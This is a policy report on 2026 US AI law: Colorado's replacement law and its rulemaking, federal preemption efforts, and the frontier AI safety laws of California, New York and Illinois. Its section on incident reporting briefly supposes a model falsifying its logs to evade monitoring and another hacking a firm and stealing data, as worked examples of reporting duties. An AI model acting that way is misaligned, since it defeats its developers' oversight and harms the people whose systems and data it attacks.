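Weiser's office took informal comments until 13 July. On 11 August it published a first draft, which also covered a separate new law on chatbot safety. The office had still not settled which decisions the law would cover. It published two competing tests for a "de minimis" factor and asked the public which to adopt.

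The choice of test can decide whether someone has any rights under the law. Suppose a landlord considers a tenant's references, payslips and automated screening score, then rejects the tenant. Under the stricter test, the score counts unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if the payslips mattered more. Under the looser test, the landlord could treat the score as de minimis because the other evidence played a significantly larger role. The tenant would then receive no explanation and have no right to a review.

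The office chose the looser test in a revised draft dated 6 October, and Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed this. The revision came out almost two weeks after the date the office had set and 20 days before the public hearing on 26 October. Businesses that had begun to prepare in August could not have known which test to prepare for.

Both drafts presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and the decision matched it. The company can rebut this by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other evidence. Crenshaw objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may agree with an accurate tool for independent reasons. That is true, but the employer or landlord has the evidence of how the reviewer decided and the rejected applicant does not, so it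 is reasonable to ask the employer or landlord to produce it. However, companies will have to document many decisions in which the software made no difference.

Other parts of the October draft would require more of companies than the statute seems to. The law requires deployers to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of the data they used, and the draft would make them name each source, down to individual data brokers. The draft would also let people obtain the final score as well as the data behind it. Crenshaw warned that applicants could use disclosed scores to work out how a fraud-detection model operates. The Chamber also complained in its letter that the office had published no estimate of what the rules would cost.

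Business groups from technology, banking and other industries raised these concerns and the shortage of time at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Three consumer groups, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the draft a positive step but objected to provisions that deployers could use to escape responsibility. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, made the same point at the hearing.

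The Chamber asked for twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties begin. The legislature set that date, 1 January 2027, in the statute, and the attorney general probably cannot change it by rule. The attorney general's office could delay the parts that exist only in its own rules, but companies would then have to follow the statute for a year without binding rules to explain it. Crenshaw asked the office to write its promise of lenient enforcement into the rules if it lacked the power to extend the date. That would give companies more assurance than the statement in the office's cover letter, especially as Weiser leaves office in January 2027 after reaching the state's limit of two consecutive terms.

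No final rules appear to have issued by early December 2026.

### The earliest date for enforcement

The April order ties the lawsuit, and therefore enforcement, to the rulemaking. xAI must file its motion for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. Colorado cannot act on any violation that occurs before the judge rules on that motion or within 14 days after the ruling.

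This order of events made sense because in April nobody knew whether the old law would survive, and a judge should not have to rule on a law that is about to change. But the pause has no fixed end date, and it will last longer if the attorney general adopts the rules late or the court rules slowly. xAI benefits from the pause and so has no reason to file before its deadline.

If the state adopts its rules on 31 December, xAI's motion would be due by 28 January 2027. The federal court's local rules normally give the state 21 days to respond and xAI another 14 to reply, so the written arguments would finish by 4 March. If the judge ruled that day, the protection would end on 18 March, and Colorado could pursue violations from 19 March. If a company could fix the problem, the state would have to wait another 60 days, until about 18 May, before suing.

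Judges usually take some time after the last brief to decide constitutional questions. If the court ruled at the end of April, the state could first sue over a fixable violation in mid-July, which is a more realistic earliest date. A hearing, an appeal or late rules could delay that first lawsuit into 2028. The state could sue sooner over a knowing or repeated violation because it would not have to offer 60 days to fix it.

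Companies will owe the law's duties from 1 January, although some law firms have described the start date as conditional. Davis Polk said the law takes effect in January provided that the rules are complete, but the statute contains no such condition. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's suit might delay the law, but the court order suspends enforcement without changing the date. The order protects companies more firmly than Weiser's promise of leniency, because xAI sued the attorney general in an official capacity and the order will also bind the next attorney general.

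If xAI wins its injunction, the pause still ends for all other companies two weeks later. They would then face enforcement of a law that a federal judge had found probably unconstitutional, at least in part. Colorado might choose not to enforce it while it appealed, but the order would not require that.

### Why Colorado rewrote the law

Colorado was already working on replacing its law when the federal government intervened, one week before legislators introduced the replacement bill. The working group's March draft, written before xAI sued, proposed repealing the 2024 provisions and regulating "automated decision making technology" in consequential decisions. When the parties to the lawsuit jointly asked for a pause, they cited the possibility that legislators would replace or amend the law, Bloomberg Government reported. Federal hostility may still have influenced the March draft, since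 the executive order came out three months earlier, and the lawsuit may have persuaded some legislators to vote for the replacement in May. But Colorado's leaders had promised to revise the law in June 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

Cost to industry explains more of what changed. Davis Polk counts the risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care among the most controversial parts of the 2024 law, and the new law omits all of them. These parts would also have required companies to spend money before anyone complained. But businesses had wanted those changes since 2024 and until then had won only a delay, so their objections alone do not explain why the legislature replaced the law in 2026.

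The first law also had defects that its supporters could admit. Holland & Knight describes its accommodations for health care, insurance, lending and education as absent or underdeveloped, so some organisations would have had to satisfy two sets of rules for the same decision. Rodriguez sponsored both laws in the Senate, and the House sponsors of the 2024 law, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, backed the new one. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. That description fits the new notices and rights of review, but it understates the loss of the duty to look for discrimination before it happens.

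Doubts within the state government made a rewrite more likely. Polis had misgivings when he signed the 2024 law, and within weeks Weiser joined him in promising to revise it. That promise kept the law under review for two years, but they could not rewrite it without the legislature. In 2026, 15 days after xAI sued, Weiser's office agreed to suspend enforcement.

The calendar best explains the timing of the agreement. When legislators failed to agree in 2025, they could still postpone the law. By May 2026 they had a finished draft and were in the last days of the final regular session before the law applied. They could have postponed it again, but replacing it let both sides settle the dispute. Legislators from both parties supported the bill, and Polis signed it at once, although he had 30 days to decide, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024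 law*.

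## Federal attempts to stop state AI laws without a federal statute

While Colorado was rewriting its law, federal officials were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. Congress considered and dropped a ban on state AI rules twice in 2025. The Trump administration then turned to lawsuits, grant conditions and agency statements, which need no new statute. By early December 2026 none of these had displaced a state AI law, though some state legislators had backed away from bills the White House opposed.

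### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. It would have covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that made it easier to deploy AI, general laws that treat AI like other technology, and provisions carrying criminal penalties. The House passed the bill on 22 May by one vote.

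States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced new or existing ones. The bill contained no federal AI rules to replace them, so it would have created a ten-year interim gap by design. Colorado could not have enforced its first AI law until 2035.

Congress can bar states from regulating without setting federal rules of its own, within limits. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot simply forbid state legislatures to pass laws, and that valid preemption must give rights to private parties or impose duties on them. Opponents could have used that ruling against a ban on state AI laws that came with no federal rule. Supporters had a good answer in the 1978 airline law, which barred states from regulating fares but did not set federal ones. The Court treated that law as valid because it gave airlines a right to be free of state rules.

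Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore recast the ban as a funding condition. States that took a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have to suspend their AI rules. Opponents warned that the wording could also endanger money already promised to states. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June to object, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026).

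Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, then negotiated a shorter version with Cruz. It would have lasted five years and exempted laws on subjects such as children's online safety and the use of a person's likeness, provided they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have fought over that condition for most of the five years. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and moved to strike the whole provision, which the Senate did on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The margin was larger than the actual opposition because Cruz and other supporters of the provision voted to strike it once the deal had failed.

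### The defence bill

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Trump publicly backed them. On 24 November 300 state policymakers wrote to Congress opposing the move, and 36 state attorneys general did the same the next day. Republican leaders had dropped the idea by 3 December, and neither chamber voted on it.

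### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 about a week later, on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objects that state laws form a patchwork of 50 regimes, that some force companies to build ideological bias into models, and that some regulate conduct outside the state. Until Congress sets a national standard, the administration is to "check the most onerous and excessive laws". Most of the order consists of instructions with deadlines.

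| Section | Instruction | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Created 9 January |
| 4 | Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Apparently still unpublished |
| 5 | Commerce to bar listed states from some broadband money | 11 March | Apparently no such notice |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Period apparently not started |
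| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its law overrides state law | 11 March | Draft issued in July |
| 8 | White House advisers to recommend legislation | No date | Published 20 March |

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general to all staff, created a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the executive order's policy. The order's suggested arguments are that a state law regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The department could have brought such suits without the order, and a state law is blocked only if a judge agrees.

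The Commerce Department's list must include at least the laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs" and those that force disclosures in violation of the Constitution. Being on the list does not affect a law's validity. But until the list exists, no state counts as "onerous" under the broadband condition, and the FCC's 90 days do not begin. The task force can sue over any state AI law, whether or not it is on the list.

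The broadband condition applies to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to connect homes and businesses. States expected to have about half of it left after paying for those connections. The order makes states with listed laws ineligible for this leftover "non-deployment" money, as far as federal law allows. It also tells every agency to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws, unless a state signs a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while it receives the grant. For a state that signed, the result would resemble the moratorium the Senate had rejected.

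The FCC's proceeding could in principle produce a binding rule that preempts state law. However, Congress gave the commission power over communications by wire and radio, and it is doubtful that this power covers AI developers' safety reports. EPIC and several state attorneys general had already objected to possible FCC preemption of state AI policy in December 2025, in a proceeding on building wired networks.

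The order exempts some state laws, but only from the legislation the White House will recommend to Congress, which must not seek to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order does not stop the task force from challenging a child-safety law in the meantime.

### What a president can do to state law

A president can direct federal agencies, decide which lawsuits federal lawyers bring, and recommend or veto bills, but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to override a state law. The Supreme Court explained the need for such authority in *Youngstown* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, partly because Congress had considered granting that power and declined. Congress's refusals in 2025 to override state AI laws put Trump in a similar position.

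Presidents have somewhat more power to override state law in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), agreements between the president and foreign governments displaced a California insurance law. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas set aside its own court procedures, even to honour a treaty obligation. Executive Order 14365 does not rely on a foreign agreement, and under its final section it creates no legal rights. A company sued under a state AI law therefore cannot use the order as a defence.

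Congress may attach conditions to federal money if it states them clearly and they relate to the purpose of the grant, but an agency can add only the conditions that the statute permits. The order seems to anticipate a challenge, since it tells the Commerce Department to describe how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects. It also cites provisions of the 2021 law that govern how states may use the money, but power over how a state spends a grant does not obviously include power to deny it the grant because of an unrelated law. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected at a June hearing that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

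### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March the White House published the legislative recommendations that the order required. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI or penalising developers for what others do with their models. States would keep general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection. The trade news site Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

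The framework has no legal force. Its effect depends on Congress, where members have since introduced several bills that differ from it.

### The FTC's draft statement

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, sixteen weeks after the order's deadline, it voted 2–0 to publish a draft policy statement, and it took comments until 31 July. When it announced the draft, the FTC (2026) said that a law such as Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

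Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the Federal Trade Commission's reasoning. AI companies have told users, openly or by implication, that their systems try to meet users' aims accurately, and users reasonably expect this. A company that deliberately steers a system towards some other aim without telling users may therefore be deceiving them. Honest errors are not deception, but a company must not mislead people about how often they occur. Wanting to comply with a state law is no defence. The commission therefore considers that federal law overrides any state law requiring undisclosed steering, because the two conflict.

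Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It fears a discrimination claim in Colorado, so it adjusts the rankings so that fewer women fall near the bottom. If employers believe the rankings reflect only suitability for the job, the FTC could treat the adjustment as deception. The company could avoid this by disclosing the adjustment "repeatedly, clearly, and conspicuously", in the words of Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). A line in the terms of service may not be enough.

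Disclosure weakens the preemption argument, because a company that adjusts its rankings and says so can obey both laws. The FTC would then have to argue that the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. Arnold & Porter suggests that it might do so by claiming that states push companies into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument is hard to make against transparency or risk-management laws, which a company can usually follow while being truthful with its customers.

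The draft's main example was also partly out of date, since Colorado had already replaced its 2024 law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The draft objects that the new law, too, could make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers, but the new law dropped the 2024 law's duty to prevent discrimination.

EPIC objected that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, which has passed no law preempting state AI laws, so an agency cannot preempt them through a policy statement. It also argued that obeying a consumer protection law does not deceive consumers, and that a company ignoring such a law is more likely to be deceiving them. In EPIC's view, the draft statement works as a threat because it discourages companies from following state laws that still bind them.

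In joint comments, the digital rights group EFF (2026), Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future agreed that the commission lacked the authority. They also argued that the draft would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. The day after the vote, Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some supporters of preemption also had doubts about free speech and whether the approach would work.

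The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a draft on 29 November and carries no effective date. Even a final version would only describe how the commission intends to enforce the Act, and a court would decide whether any state law was preempted. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar claim by the Food and Drug Administration, which had asserted in the introduction to a rule that its approval of drug labels overrode state lawsuits. The FTC could still open investigations based on its theory, and a company might change its behaviour to avoid one.

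### Lawsuits after Colorado

In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law. This appears to be the department's only attempt so far to have a court strike down a state AI law. The task force may not have run the case. Jenner & Block noted that the department's announcement did not mention it and that the complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce, the first ground listed in the order. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, criticized "woke DEI ideology" in the announcement, as quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

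The department took a smaller part in a case over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, software that makes nude or sexualised images of real people. The state can fine a company up to $500,000 per violation if its website or app lets users make such images, even without the company's knowledge. xAI, whose Grok chatbot can generate images, sued on free-speech grounds. On 18 August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give its views without joining the case.

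The Justice Department argued that the Minnesota law reaches further than federal law, which requires a knowing act and exempts matters of public concern. For example, it said the Minnesota law might cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool because of how it defines "intimate part". The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

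Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification apps, so the state can impose fines while xAI's lawsuit continues, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported on 4 September. Minnesota enacted the law on 7 May, and xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Frank accepted that the constitutional questions were complex, but he reasoned that a company facing irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

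xAI had sued earlier in Colorado, 82 days before the law was due to apply, but that state also agreed to a pause, while Minnesota opposed every request. The two states' attitudes probably explain the different results better than the federal filings or the company's timing.

### Broadband money

No state appears to have lost broadband money because of an AI law, but the Commerce Department has delayed most of the leftover money for every state. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) put the sum at $21 billion. On 6 March Arielle Roth, head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, postponed the notice due on 11 March, citing the volume of comments. On 30 June she told a House subcommittee that the agency had made "no final decision" on the AI condition.

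In early September the NTIA directed part of the non-deployment money to homes and businesses that still lacked service. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that guidance on other uses would follow once the agency knew more about what this round would cost. The round could take up to 277 days, running into June 2027. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that senators from both parties pressed for an answer later in September.

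The administration has been more willing to use BEAD against other state policies. California accepted its funding in November but disputed conditions affecting its net neutrality rules and its requirement that some telephone companies serve anyone who asks (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). That dispute may give an early indication of how far a court would let the department go with an AI condition.

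### Pressure on Republican-led states

The White House also lobbied Republican state politicians directly. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, names Florida and Utah as targets.

In Utah, a bill by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for safety and child protection. The White House sent legislators a memo in February 2026 calling the bill "unfixable", and the legislature adjourned in March without passing it. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis wanted AI consumer protections and insisted that the state had a right to act. The state Senate passed a bill, but the House, whose Republican leaders preferred to leave the subject to the federal government, did not take it up in the regular session.

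### Federal controls on AI developers

In 2026 the federal government began to control AI developers, though not by replacing state laws. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

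Export controls are legally binding because a 2018 statute gave the Commerce Department power over exports of sensitive technology. They affected companies faster than any other federal measure described here, but they left state AI laws untouched, and developers had few published standards to plan around. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

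The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's November article *What's In A Name?*) On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies must therefore choose auditors a month before the standards are due.

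A company that misses these dates breaks no statute, although the FTC could treat a broken public promise as deceptive. Signing the Accord also gives a developer no defence against state law, so it must still meet any state duties that apply, including audits under a state's own rules.

### The effect on state bills

States kept legislating. EPIC, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that about 1,400 AI bills had been introduced by July 2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025. MultiState found that lawmakers in both parties were still proposing them. Minnesota's nudification ban passed by 197 votes to 1, five months after the executive order. However, MultiState notes that most enacted laws put no duties on companies that develop or use AI.

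Federal pressure may have mattered more for particular bills, but a bill's failure alone does not show this, because more than 80% of state AI bills fail. The best evidence comes from Utah, where the White House objected to a specific bill in a memo and the legislature, controlled by the president's party, then let it die. Even there, the memo does not show how legislators would have voted without the objection. In Florida, an ongoing dispute between DeSantis and the House leadership is another possible explanation for failure.

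MultiState reports that Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI legislation in 2026 because of the threat to broadband money. If so, the threat worked without the Commerce Department carrying it out. Colorado narrowed its law during the same months, but its leaders had been promising changes since 2024.

The missing list may have made the broadband threat more effective, because legislators who do not know which laws count as "onerous" have a reason to avoid any law that might. A list from the department would reassure the states left off it and allow the others to sue. There is no evidence that officials delayed for this reason, and the NTIA gave an ordinary administrative one. But a state whose legislature meets for only a few months each year can lose a full year waiting for a federal decision.

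## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed an AI law eight days after Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. California had enacted a similar law three months earlier, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All three laws regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models, and they share long identical passages.

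### How the texts came to match

California passed a frontier AI law on its second attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that report. A California Assembly committee analysis called it much narrower than SB 1047 and described its approach as "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The text gives no start date, so its duties began on the state's default date, 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) confirms. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

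New York's legislature acted before California's, passing the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December, after California's law was complete. In her signing memo, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced the original provisions with text based on California's law, including several of its legislative findings almost word for word.

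New York's amendment to the RAISE Act removed a provision that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The original RAISE Act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Taken literally, these dates mean the stricter original version was in force for eight days, though there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

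The Illinois legislature sent SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, to Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June 2026. He signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois took its definitions and whistleblower rules from California, and its shorter reporting deadline and state filings from New York. It added yearly independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires.

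The order in which the bills were signed mattered more than the order in which legislatures passed them. New York's legislature passed its bill before California's did, but California's became law first and supplied the common text.

### What the three laws require

The laws apply to a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue, including that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have heavier duties, and only they face the civil penalties for missing reports or documents.

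All three laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

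Every large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

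None of the laws sets a safety standard that a company's framework must meet. Each company chooses its own standard, and the state can penalise the company for breaking it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach for SB 53. It argues that companies hold much of the expertise, that premature rules could entrench bad policy, and that disclosure gives government evidence for better rules later.

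When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on topics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part. They also send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries matter because companies may use a model for months before releasing it.

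Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which are of four kinds:

- someone gains access to model weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

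California and Illinois also protect employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there must rely on the state's general employment law.

### Where the laws differ

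The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
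| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
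| State filing | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Power to make rules | Only to recognise federal reporting rules | Broad, including new reporting duties | No general power |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

The California and New York laws have nothing like Illinois's audits. The auditor must have access to unredacted material and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by following its own framework. Nobody has to certify that the framework is good enough, so a developer with modest commitments could pass more easily than one with ambitious ones.

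The New York and Illinois filings could also cause a timing problem. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement of its owners and contacts on file. Each state must first prescribe the form. If either state's office is late in doing so, companies that want to comply will have no form to file, although the daily penalty of $1,000 applies only after notice and a hearing.

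Lawyers also disagree about when Illinois's transparency reports begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 1 January 2028, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the framework and audits as starting then. The statute sets the 2028 date for the framework and audits but gives no separate date for the reports. The better reading is that the basic report is due from January 2027. The start date for the risk summaries is less clear, because they must describe assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. In practice, a large developer will already have a framework for California.

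### An incident found on a Monday

Suppose a large developer uses a frontier model internally and sells it across the United States. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027, its safety team learns that, outside any test, the model has been falsifying its activity logs to avoid monitoring. The evidence is strong enough to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred.

The company must report to New York's new office, Illinois's emergency agency and Illinois's attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday 10 June, and to California's Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday 22 June. If the team finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws also require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 8 June.

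One document would serve for all these reports, because each state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain description, and each lets the company amend the report later. It makes sense to send the same report to all four offices by Thursday, so the 72-hour rule becomes the national deadline in practice.

It is less certain when the clock starts. California counts from "discovering" the incident, and Illinois from learning facts that support a reasonable belief. New York's text includes both a reasonable belief and a determination that the incident occurred, but does not specify which one starts the clock. If the team suspects a problem on Monday and confirms it on Friday, California's deadline could move to 26 June, while New York and Illinois might argue that the team already had a reasonable belief on Monday.

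If the company misses every deadline, each state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. The combined maximum of $3 million is less than 0.6% of any large developer's yearly revenue. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has the same duty to report but faces no civil penalty under these provisions.

If the model instead broke into another firm's systems, stole customer records and caused $40 million of damage, without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would probably not have to report an incident in any of the three states. Unauthorised access to weights and loss of control count as incidents only if they cause death or injury, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk.

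Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. By then, New York and Illinois had copied the definition that left this gap, so all three legislatures would now have to act to correct it.

### Accepting a federal rule instead

SB 53 offers a way to avoid duplicate incident reports if the federal government sets its own rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then meets California's reporting duty by complying with that rule, and a breach of it is also a breach of state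 law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

This arrangement prevents an interim gap because the state duty stops applying only when an equivalent federal duty exists, and it resumes if the federal duty weakens. The federal vehicle-safety statute avoids a gap in a similar way. But California's provision cannot stop Congress from preempting the whole Act, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

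New York copied the provision and added a condition. A developer relying on a federal rule must send New York a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities, so the state still receives the information when its own procedure is not used.

Illinois allows a federal rule to substitute for its whole Act, including the framework and filings, but its conditions are stricter. The federal rule must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. Illinois's agency must designate any federal rule that qualifies, while the California and New York offices may decline to.

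The draft federal bill released in June 2026 would allow 15 days for most incident reports, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would match California's deadline but be longer than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. If the federal rule left the state laws in place, a developer could rely on it in California but would still owe separate reports in New York and Illinois.

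No federal rule appears to qualify yet. The internal-control standards due by 31 January 2027 under the White House Accord might qualify in California and New York, because those states accept guidance documents as well as binding rules. The government would have to publish the standards in one of those forms and include incident reporting at least as strict as each state's.

### A threshold that may miss leading models

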